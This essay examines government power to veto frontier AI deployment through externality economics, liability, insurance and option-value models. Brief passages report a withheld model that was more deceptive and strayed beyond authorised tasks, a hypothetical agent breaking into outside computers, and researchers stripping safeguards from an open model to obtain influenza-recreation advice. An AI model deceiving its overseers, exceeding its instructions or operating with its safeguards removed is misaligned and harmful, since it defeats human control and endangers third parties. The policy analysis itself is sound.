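# Government power to block the deployment of powerful technologies that harm third parties

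## What is a deployment veto, and which harms is it meant to contain?

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of AI models that fail safety tests. Two days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

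Amodei asked for a deployment veto, a public authority's legal power to stop a deployment before it starts or to end one under way. Deployment means making a technology available for use. For a drug or a car, that mostly means selling it. For an AI model, it can mean general release, access for a few chosen customers, use by the developer's own staff, or publication of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model). The current argument is mainly about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The power is much older than AI, and regulators of medicines and aircraft use it routinely.

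### Harm to people outside the deal

The usual reason for giving a government such a power is that some products harm people who take no part in making, selling or using them. Economists call this harm an external cost, a negative externality or a spillover. The standard example is a factory whose smoke drifts over the houses downwind. The owner pays for coal and labour, and the buyer pays the owner, but neither pays for the neighbours' soiled laundry or damaged lungs. The factory therefore makes more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay for that damage.

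Suppose a developer sells access to an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software, and one customer uses it to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. The patients neither bought the model nor agreed to its use. Past attacks give a fairly clear idea of what they could lose. After criminals hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays), clinics across the state closed and patients lost their elective procedures, according to Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety*. Fox News did not link that attack to AI, but hackers now use AI to speed up attacks on hospitals' remote-access systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Qilin ransomware racks up 168 healthcare victims*.

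Smoke comes straight out of the chimney, whereas in the hospital case someone with bad intentions uses the product to cause the harm. The developer can truthfully say that it never meant the model for burglary. It can still make such misuse much less likely by building safeguards, watching for abuse and choosing its customers, but these measures take the developer time and money while most of the benefit goes to strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a typical market failure. Its example is a model that people use to make fake sexual images of someone without her consent. She suffers the harm, and the cost of developing the product doesn't include it.

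Harm to users is a weaker reason to block deployment. Someone whose chatbot gives bad tax advice can stop paying, warn other people, or sue, and the developer loses the sale. These remedies are imperfect because users often can't judge what they are buying, which is a large part of why patients have a drug regulator. But sometimes a warning label or a published test result can inform users well enough without blocking the product. A warning label on an AI model doesn't protect the hospital patient, who will never read it and has no purchase to cancel.

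Third parties at home do at least have courts and votes, and a government that answers to them has some reason to act on their behalf. People abroad mostly lack even that. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers build AI systems in one country and deploy them in others, so the harm may land far from where anyone trained the model. A clinic in Nairobi has no vote in American elections, and the Kenyan government has little hold over a company in San Francisco. If the argument for a veto is that the people who get hurt have no say in the transaction, then it is strongest for third parties, and strongest of all for the foreign ones. (Awkwardly, they are also the people for whom the government holding the veto has the least political reason to use it.)

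Some harms to third parties, such as motorcycle noise, do not justify a ban. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), the proposal that accompanied Amodei's essay, would limit the power to block deployment to catastrophic risks.

### Who has to act, and what silence means

A veto can take several legal forms, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the regulator does nothing.

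| Form of veto | Who has to act | If the regulator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer applies, and the regulator must say yes | The product stays off the market |
| Notice and waiting period | The developer gives notice, and the regulator must object before the deadline | Release goes ahead when the period ends |
| Court order | The regulator must sue and persuade a judge | Release goes ahead |
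| Recall after release | The regulator must order the withdrawal | The product stays in use |

The best-known version of the first form is the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call it approval regulation: the regulator requires the firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. They insist that approval regulation must combine both powers. Many other rules keep products off a market without requiring experiments, or require experiments without giving anyone the power to block a sale. When one agency holds both powers, each strengthens the other, because a firm that needs the regulator's approval has to run its tests the way the regulator wants.

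The same system uses the notice form one step earlier. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the FDA and may begin the trial 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency orders a hold.

Under the court form of the veto, officials need a court's approval to block a deployment. Anthropic's framework includes this as one option, with an exception for emergencies, when the agency could immediately impose a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The model would stay blocked without a court's approval until the court ruled or the period ended.

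Recall is the form that most resembles the June 2026 order, and Anthropic used the word "recalling" when it objected. Real systems tend to combine several forms. For example, the FDA can put a clinical trial on hold, refuse to approve a drug for sale, and withdraw a drug it approved years ago.

Lawyers and economists also sort these powers by timing. Ex ante regulation acts before harm occurs, through licences and bans, and ex post regulation acts afterwards, through lawsuits and fines. Recalls are hard to classify this way. Carpenter and Ezell define the terms relative to authorisation, so they count any removal from the market as ex post. If the terms are defined relative to the harm, a recall that happens before anyone gets hurt is ex ante. This second definition is more useful for deciding whether to prevent damage or make someone pay for it.

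Much of what governments currently do about AI is not a veto in any of these forms, because the developer still decides whether to release. Disclosure duties are the most common example. Bengio and colleagues describe California's law SB 53 as setting transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of a 2023 executive order (since revoked) that required developers to report certain test results to the US government, but no approval depended on those results. A developer that reported alarming results honestly and on time would have complied even if it then released the model.

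A fine may not stop a bad release, because a rich enough company can decide to pay it. Anthropic writes of a power to "block or deter" unsafe models, and its framework lists fines for deploying a badly safeguarded model separately from prohibitions on deploying at all. A fine for releasing a model *without permission* is different, because a regulator uses it to enforce a veto. Several developers have also published voluntary commitments to hold back a model above some level of danger. Meta's framework, for instance, rules out releasing a model in its "High" tier. A company may well keep such a commitment, but it can also change it.

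### Which deployments can a government reverse?

A recall is only as effective as the government's ability to enforce it, which for AI models depends on the stage of deployment.

AI models are usually deployed first inside the company that develops them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as a provider developing a model and making it available for use within its own organization. Staff might use the model to write software or to help build its successor. Deployment is in one sense easiest to reverse at this stage, since the company can simply stop using the model, but a regulator cannot stop a deployment it does not know about. Product law also tends to impose duties when a product enters the market, which leaves gaps in current rules for frontier AI, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

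A veto that applies only at launch would miss earlier testing, internal use and theft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) notes that the line between developing and deploying is blurry in practice, because developers try models out on staff and hired testers long before launch. It adds that some models may never be sold, because their owners would rather use them to produce inventions and sell those. Outsiders can also steal a model before launch. The wording of a statute therefore matters, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) found that in most cases the term "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release.

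From there access widens, first perhaps to selected customers and then to anyone with an account, through an app or an API (which lets other people's software send requests to the model). The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor and limit use, revoke one customer's access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. These are some of the controls described in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Access can end quickly. The letter containing the June order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and about a day later both models were off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

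Even for a hosted model, cutting off access can prevent only future harm, and not all of it. It does not undo what people have already done with the model, such as stealing hospital records. A customer may also have used the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation, and an order to the original developer would not affect that copy.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses all of those controls over every downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can strip out the safeguards, retrain the model for another purpose and pass the result on, without the developer's help or knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model later, but nobody can reverse a release. The framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models of its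 own, so the point does not come only from opponents of open release. Sites that host downloads can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated attacker will find another copy.

Recall is close to useless for published weights, so a government that wants a veto has to use it before release. Staged deployment, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) covers, can make that choice less all-or-nothing. The developer widens access in steps and watches for unexpected uses before the model is fully open. A regulator could similarly permit hosted access first and decide about the weights later, when it has some evidence from actual use.

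### False approval and false refusal

A regulator with any of these powers can err by approving a harmful product (a false approval) or by blocking or delaying a beneficial one (a false refusal). The victims of a false approval tend to be identifiable, and some have lawyers, while most people who would have gained from a product that never arrived don't know it.

The form of the veto affects which mistake a slow or understaffed agency will make. If release needs approval, a backlog causes temporary false refusals by delaying technologies that should be allowed, but if release goes ahead unless someone objects, sues or recalls, it causes false approvals by leaving harmful technologies in use. More staff would help in both cases but wouldn't remove what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Evidence about AI risks emerges slowly while the models change quickly, so acting early may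 entrench a useless or harmful rule, and waiting may leave people exposed.

A crude calculation shows how much reversibility matters. Let *p* be the probability that a model is harmful, *H* the harm its release would then do, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a harmless model. Approval has an expected loss of *pH*, and refusal has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, so refusal has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). Suppose the developer wants to publish the model's weights, and *H* is twenty times *B*. The regulator should then refuse if the chance of harm is above about 5%. Now suppose the developer only hosts the model, and the regulator can spot trouble and cut off access after a tenth of the damage. *H* falls to twice *B*, and the threshold rises to 33%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a regulator with the same doubts about the same model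 could be justified in letting the developer host it but not publish its weights.

*H* is hard to estimate because it should count only the harm that release *adds*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem for published weights. When a developer withholds a capable AI model, others steal or distil a substitute, or wait for a foreign competitor to publish one. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years, with a constant chance of success at every moment. After one year, about 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have an equivalent anyway. Immediate release would help the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so on these assumptions withholding holds back defenders more.

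Those rates are assumptions, not measurements, and Commey does not conclude that release is better. Release would give opportunistic attackers nearly the full value of such a model, since they have no other way to get one. Commey's analysis also adds a one-time penalty for release because nobody can recall the weights. Each of the four policies Commey compared, from tightly controlled access to nearly unrestricted publication, came out best under some inputs. A refusal might therefore work as intended against amateurs, but one aimed at a foreign intelligence service might mainly hold back the people who look after hospital networks.

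## When is blocking a deployment better than making its developer pay for the harm?

A government that has doubts about a model can still allow its release and make the developer pay for any harm that follows. Economists have tended to like this option because a developer usually knows more than any official about what its product can do and what a safeguard would cost. Having to pay for harm to third parties gives the developer a reason to use that knowledge, and officials don't need to guess the right level of safety. Blocking makes more sense when the government can't work out what the developer owes or can't collect it, or when money can't repair the damage.

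### Taxes and bargains

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou made the case for taxing harm in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). If each tonne of a factory's smoke does $50 of damage to the houses downwind, the state charges the factory $50 a tonne. The owner cuts smoke wherever that costs less than the tax, and pays the tax on the rest. The state has to measure the smoke and know how it affects people, but it doesn't need to know how the furnaces work.

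A frontier model has no obvious unit to tax, as carbon has the tonne. A tax on each request would fall almost entirely on harmless use, so the state would have to tax the release itself, charging the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If officials thought a model had a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage (roughly what Germany produces in a year), the tax would be $50 billion. The developer might reply that the true chance is a hundredth of that, and nobody has a long enough record of similar releases to settle the argument. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that such taxes fall short partly because people hold different beliefs about the risk. An official who did know the probability and size of the harm would already have most of the information needed to decide whether to block the release.

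Ronald Coase objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people involved can sometimes settle the matter themselves. Suppose a factory's smoke does $800 of damage a year to its neighbours, and a filter costs $300. If the neighbours have a legal right to clean air, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the neighbours can offer it $500 to install one, which leaves both sides better off. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the legal right affects only who pays for it.

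Bargaining works if the legal rights are clear, the parties can find each other, and haggling costs little compared with what is at stake. Coase knew that these conditions often fail. He complained that economists compared flawed markets with an imaginary perfect regulator, when real regulation also costs money and goes wrong. Some bargaining over AI is feasible. For example, a large software company could pay a developer for early access to a model and use it to repair its own products first. But the patients whose records a hacker will lock next year don't know that they will be victims. Even if they did, millions would have to agree on an offer, and each would prefer that the others paid.

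### Can a court make the developer pay?

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, requires less forecasting by the government because a court can assess the damage after it happens. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the standard model. A firm spends *x* on care. An accident does harm *h* and has probability *p*(*x*), which falls as the firm spends more. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, the firm pays *h* after every accident it causes, whether or not it was careless. Its expected costs are then also *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, so it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest.

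Most accident law instead uses negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. This rule also leads firms to take proper care, provided the court sets the standard correctly. But a firm has no reason to limit the activity itself, since it pays nothing for accidents that happen despite its care. A developer could test every model conscientiously and still release too many. Shavell mentions research and development as something that courts would struggle to include in the standard of care. That is one reason to prefer strict liability for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a gradual legal shift toward strict liability for high-risk systems, including proposals to presume that an AI system was defective and make the developer prove otherwise.

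*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published 1984), the classic comparison of liability with safety regulation, considers four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

A frontier developer clearly knows more than the government does, because it has the training records, the internal test results and the logs of what customers do. Governments know some things that it doesn't, such as which hospitals a foreign hacking group has been probing, and an agency that sees several developers' results can compare them. Neither side can reliably predict what strangers will manage to do with a new model. The developer's greater knowledge therefore favours liability, but less strongly than it would for a company that makes ladders, whose uses are easier to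 predict.

The case for blocking is stronger when the developer couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion. A court could take at most $100 billion, so the developer's expected bill is $1 billion, or 2% of the expected harm. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $25 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $500 million in expected damages. If the safeguard cost $2 billion, a company that cared only about its shareholders would skip it.

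A court can't fix this by awarding higher damages, because the company is already losing everything it has. A higher share price adds less to what the company can pay than it seems to, since much of a young company's market value depends on expected future profits, and that value could vanish on the day of the catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that large firms can be judgment-proof too, and cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability. Pigou's tax would avoid the problem, because the developer could pay $50 billion more easily than $5 trillion, but only if somebody could calculate the tax. If the harm were $1 billion, however, the same developer could pay in full, and this argument for a veto would not apply.

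The case for blocking is also stronger when the developer is more likely to escape a lawsuit. A hospital hit by ransomware may never learn who attacked it, let alone which AI model the attacker used. If the attacker is caught, the developer will argue that a criminal did the harm, that the hospital had not updated its software, and that a rival's model would have worked just as well. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes cases in which victims would have trouble proving causation, fault or a defect, even with an expert's help.

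Publishing a model's weights lengthens the causal chain from developer to harm, since someone else may have removed the safeguards. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, recounts an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus.

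In principle, a court can raise damages to make up for the cases in which injurers escape liability. If injurers pay in only one case out of twenty, Shavell's formula multiplies the award by twenty, which restores the right incentive on average. But a $10 billion harm then requires a $200 billion award, which the developer can't pay, so the developer is judgment-proof again and its incentive to prevent the harm is still too weak.

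The last factor, administrative cost, depends on how many products there are. Courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to examine harmless products as well. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Checking in advance each of the thousands of small programs that businesses build on top of AI models would be very wasteful. But only a few companies make frontier models, and even an expensive examination would cost much less than training the model.

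Shavell concluded that societies had, broadly speaking, been sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate major hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, liability suits most of the harm that a frontier model might do, such as bad advice or a botched software update, while regulation suits the rare harms that would bankrupt the developer or that nobody could trace.

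A government can also combine regulation with liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither is enough alone, because regulators know too little and injurers can sometimes escape paying. When both are used, the regulator can set a looser standard than it would need without liability, since the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires.

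### Stronger forms of liability

Defenders of liability can accept all of this and answer that the law should change. A regulator can write rules only for dangers that somebody has thought of, while a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for others. Liability also doesn't delay harmless products. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, modelled a choice between two competing lines of technology and found that liability does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, depending on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits.

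In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes holding developers strictly liable, requiring them to carry insurance, and expanding punitive damages, which courts normally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. No court can collect damages after a catastrophe, so Weil would have courts charge developers for the risk of one after a near miss. Suppose an AI agent exceeds its instructions, breaks into outside computers and does $50 million of damage before its owners stop it. The court would estimate the chance that the same failure would have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, and add the expected loss to the award. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the disaster, because the same precautions would also prevent the $50 million incident and the award that follows it.

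How much harm Weil's proposal can cover depends on how often near misses precede disasters. The developer in the example above expects to pay $1 billion of its $50 billion in expected harm, so punitive damages have to cover the other $49 billion. If there is a 50% chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $98 billion, which the company could just about pay. If the chance is 10%, the award would have to be $490 billion, and no court could collect that. For a smaller catastrophe of $500 billion, punitive damages have to cover only $4 billion, so a $40 billion award would be enough at the same 10% chance. The proposal could therefore cover much larger harms than ordinary liability can, but it is less effective for the very largest, and it does nothing about a disaster that comes without a near miss.

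If developers must buy insurance, their insurers have reason to inspect their safeguards and charge more for worse ones, since the insurers will have to pay for the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that the law has to require the purchase because a company without the assets to pay damages gains nothing by insuring against them. But if insurers can't observe how careful a developer is, the requirement can make the developer less careful, because a fully insured company loses less from an accident.

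Compulsory insurance would give private insurers a kind of veto, because a developer that couldn't find cover would be unable to release its model. Unlike regulators, insurers have their own money at stake. But no insurer could pay $5 trillion, so the law would have to cap the cover, and harm above the cap could still exceed what the developer could pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent. US law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and it limits their total liability. It also forbids them to run a reactor without a government licence, so the precedent supports combining insurance with a government veto at least as well as it supports replacing the veto with insurance.

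Courts make mistakes, and the prospect of an unpredictable verdict can discourage a developer from releasing something useful. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that when an activity does more good for society than for the firm, it can be better to judge the firm's safety beforehand and then reduce or remove its liability if it complies. On that view, an approval regime could increase the number of useful models that reach the market. However, an approved developer would have less reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed.

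### How far do disclosure and self-restraint reach?

Disclosure is useful only to people who can act on the information. Customers who know how risky a product is will pay less for it, and Shavell points out that perfectly informed customers would give a firm the right incentives without any liability. Third parties have no such leverage, but some can still use a warning. If a hospital's security staff learn what a model can do before its release, they have time to repair their systems, though a small clinic may have neither the money nor the skill to do so. Published test results also help courts decide what a developer knew.

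Self-restraint requires a company to give up revenue to protect people who pay it nothing, and to keep doing so while its rivals sell. Two cases from late 2026 show that companies sometimes do hold models back. In one, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, without a regulator ordering it to. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in its own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

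The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about external costs. Paying customers also dislike a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to hold it back even if it cared nothing for outsiders. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed test run with its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. OpenAI itself rated the model's cyber risk "Critical". Its decision to release the model therefore depended on safeguards, and other people would bear most of the harm if those safeguards failed.

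Anthropic's case is a better test of whether a company will give up sales to protect third parties. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Misuse mostly hurts third parties, so Anthropic gave up sales largely for their benefit. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

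Such a pause binds only the company that announces it, and nobody outside the company can require it to continue. In February 2026, Anthropic had already dropped earlier unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Other developers also keep working, and the least cautious developer is the least likely to volunteer. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate covers only the training delay, and holding back a release could still spare people harm from that particular model.

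### When a limit beats a price

Taxes and liability put a price on harm and let the developer decide how much to cause, while a veto sets a limit. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) worked out when prices work better and when limits do, for a regulator who doesn't know what compliance will cost. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result either way, by ordering the best quantity or by setting the price that leads firms to choose it.

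Let *q* be the amount of some good thing, such as clean air or, here, protection against misuse. It brings benefits *B*(*q*) and costs *C*(*q*). The advantage of a price over a limit is then approximately

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

The price does better than the limit when Δ is positive, and worse when it is negative. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of protection. *C*″, which is positive, is the rate at which marginal cost rises as protection increases. *B*″ is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes as protection increases. It is negative because the first safeguards usually do more good than the last ones.

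Suppose protection costs *a* more per unit than the regulator expected. Under a fixed price, the developer responds by providing *a*/*C*″ less of it, and this flexibility saves σ²/(2*C*″) on average. But the amount of protection now varies with the developer's costs, and the more sharply the benefit curve bends, the more the harm from a shortfall exceeds the gain from an equal surplus. This variation loses |*B*″|σ²/(2*C*″²) on average. Δ is the saving minus this loss, so the limit is better whenever |*B*″| is greater than *C*″.

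With σ² = 4 and *C*″ = 1, a gently bending benefit curve (*B*″ = −0.5) gives Δ = +1, and a sharply bending one (*B*″ = −5) gives Δ = −8. Disease can produce a sharp bend. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average and dies out if they infect fewer, so a small shortfall in protection near that threshold can let an outbreak grow that would otherwise have died out. A regulator who set the price slightly too low would discover the mistake when the outbreak grew. Online fraud is closer to the gentle case, because the ten-thousandth scam does about as much damage as the first, so a price is adequate.

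Two refinements in Weitzman's paper also favour limits for frontier AI. First, prices have an advantage when many firms have independent costs, because the firms that can provide protection cheaply then provide more of it. Frontier developers are few and use similar methods, so this advantage is small. Second, the case for limits is stronger when protection is most expensive where it is most valuable. That seems likely for AI, since the most capable models are probably both the hardest to safeguard and the most dangerous without safeguards. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extended the rule to pollution that crosses borders and found that each government should still compare the slopes of its own marginal benefits and costs.

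The formula is an approximation that works when errors about cost are fairly small, and it compares one fixed price with one fixed limit. A tax whose rate rose steeply with the danger could do better than either, if regulators could design one. A veto is also a crude limit, often a yes or no for a whole model, so a badly informed regulator can cause large losses by setting it in the wrong place.

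### The value of waiting

In Weitzman's model, the regulator chooses once and can't revise the choice. A real regulator can often wait and learn more, which matters most when a mistake would be permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently showed that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation undervalues waiting in such cases. For example, someone who leaves a forest standing this year can still choose next year whether to cut it down, a choice they would lose by cutting it now. Keeping that choice open has value, called option value, even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk.

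In a simple example, a model has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 10 a year, and a 20% chance of being harmful and doing net damage of 30 a year. The expected gain per year is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The developer can publish the weights, which nobody can undo, or host the model and withdraw it if necessary. The decision covers two years, and after the first year everyone may learn whether the model is harmful.

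| Decision in the first year | Total value if the truth emerges with time | Total value if the truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Release nothing | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Host the model | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

Publishing at once has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But waiting is worth twice as much if time will reveal whether the model is harmful, because the developer can then publish it only if it proves harmless. Hosting is worth even more because it brings the first year's benefits and keeps the option to stop. That holds only if people can bear the damage a harmful model would do in its first year. If that damage were 1,000, hosting would be a terrible idea too.

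In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) built a fuller model in which a new technology spreads across many sectors of the economy while society learns about its risks. They found that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because a more productive technology would do more damage if it went wrong, and so it is worth learning more before relying on it. Companies that don't bear all of the damage adopt the technology inefficiently. The published version finds that a single rule for every sector helps but generally doesn't fix this. This suggests that a regulator might let an AI model write advertisements well before letting the same model run a power grid.

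In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Gans argued that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, delaying adoption also delays the evidence, and faster adoption can be better, especially when it is reversible. Waiting has its lowest value in that case, shown in the table's right-hand column. But this argument supports hosted release much more than publishing weights, because early evidence of harm is little use to a regulator who can no longer act on it.

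David Collingridge described the same bind, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge favored choosing technologies whose mistakes people could correct cheaply over trying to make better forecasts. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a related argument that governments should keep as many options open as they can before transformative AI arrives, partly because law often lags behind technology.

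The precautionary principle is a blunter response to the same uncertainty. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Arbel and colleagues apply a precautionary approach to AI, arguing that neither its benefits nor its harms are knowable at present, so governments should oversee the technology itself as well as its separate uses. It is reasonable, on this principle, not to demand proof of harm before acting. Stronger versions would forbid anything that nobody has shown to be safe. Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that wrongly blocking a technology can also do serious harm, so a principle that forbids every serious risk would forbid the blocking too. Option-value analysis avoids this objection because it recommends waiting only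 if the expected lessons are worth more than the losses from delay.

A regulator may learn both as time passes and as a technology is used. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm gains more from success, or suffers less from harm, than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best policy is to cap how far the technology may grow each period and to raise the cap as evidence comes in. No other policy in the model guarantees a better worst-case result, whatever the firm privately learns.

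The regulator doesn't need to tax or supervise the firm below the cap. A firm this willing to take risks will go slower than the law allows only if it sees enough value in waiting, and its caution then benefits everyone else too. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway, whereas it could have reason to abandon a long pause announced in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They don't say where a cap on AI should be today, or whether governments need one yet.

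## Does a veto by itself give developers the right incentives?

A regulator with a veto decides whether a finished product may reach the public. By then the developer has chosen what to build, and it may have had good commercial reasons to choose something riskier than society would want. Guerreiro and colleagues built a formal model of this problem. In the January 2024 version of their paper, they found that developers who need approval still build AI that is too risky. In the March 2025 version, they found that compulsory testing followed by approval gives the best possible result. The results differ because the developer in the later model no longer chooses what to build.

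### What the developer and society each want

In the January 2024 model, a single developer chooses its AI system's novelty, ℓ, or how far the system departs from existing technology. The benefit, *u*(ℓ), rises with novelty, but the effects on outsiders become harder to predict. The external effect, φ, is a random number that may be positive or negative. Both directions do harm, so harm depends on φ². The expected value of φ² is zero for existing technology and rises with novelty.

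There are *N* households. Each user's benefit grows with the number of users, as with a messaging app, and every household suffers more harm as use spreads, whether or not it bought the product. If everyone uses the system, the total benefit is *uN*² and the harm to each household is φ²*N*². The figures below are in units of *N*², so that factor drops out. The developer charges users everything the system is worth to them, and so collects all of *u*. It also suffers φ² itself, like any household. Leaving aside the cost of development, release brings

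developer's gain = *u* − φ²

society's gain = *u* − (*N* + 1)φ²

Once φ is known, the developer releases the system if φ² ≤ *u*, but society is better off only if φ² ≤ *u*/(*N* + 1). With *N* = 99 and *u* = 100, those limits are 100 and 1. If φ² is 0.5, both the developer and society gain from the release. If φ² is 200, the developer withdraws the system on its own, because its share of the harm exceeds its revenue. A veto matters when φ² is between 1 and 100, because the developer then wants a release that makes society worse off. At φ² = 10, for example, the developer gains 90 and society loses 900.

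The same limits apply to testing. In the first of the model's two periods, the developer can either sell to everyone or test the system on a tiny group. Both reveal φ, but testing gives up most of the first period's sales. The developer tests only if the expected value of φ² is above 100, while testing is better for society whenever that value is above 1.

### The harm that gets approved

Suppose a regulator takes over the decisions to test and release a system. It orders a test whenever society would want one, and approves release only if φ² ≤ *u*/(*N* + 1). Every decision about a finished system is now correct, but Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the developer still builds a system that is too novel, provided that the expected harm from approved systems rises with novelty.

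In an invented example, two designs cost the same to develop, and testing is free. Design A has *u* = 100 and no external effect. Design B has *u* = 210 and an even chance of φ² = 1.9 or φ² = 50. The limit on φ² for B is 210/100 = 2.1, so the regulator approves B if φ² = 1.9 and blocks it if φ² = 50.

| Expected gain | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, no regulation | 100 | 184.05 |
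| Society, no regulation | 100 | −2,385 |
| Developer, with a veto | 100 | 104.05 |
| Society, with a veto | 100 | 10 |

With a veto, the developer expects (210 − 1.9)/2 = 104.05 from B, so it builds B. Society gets (210 − 190)/2 = 10 instead of the 100 it could have had from A.

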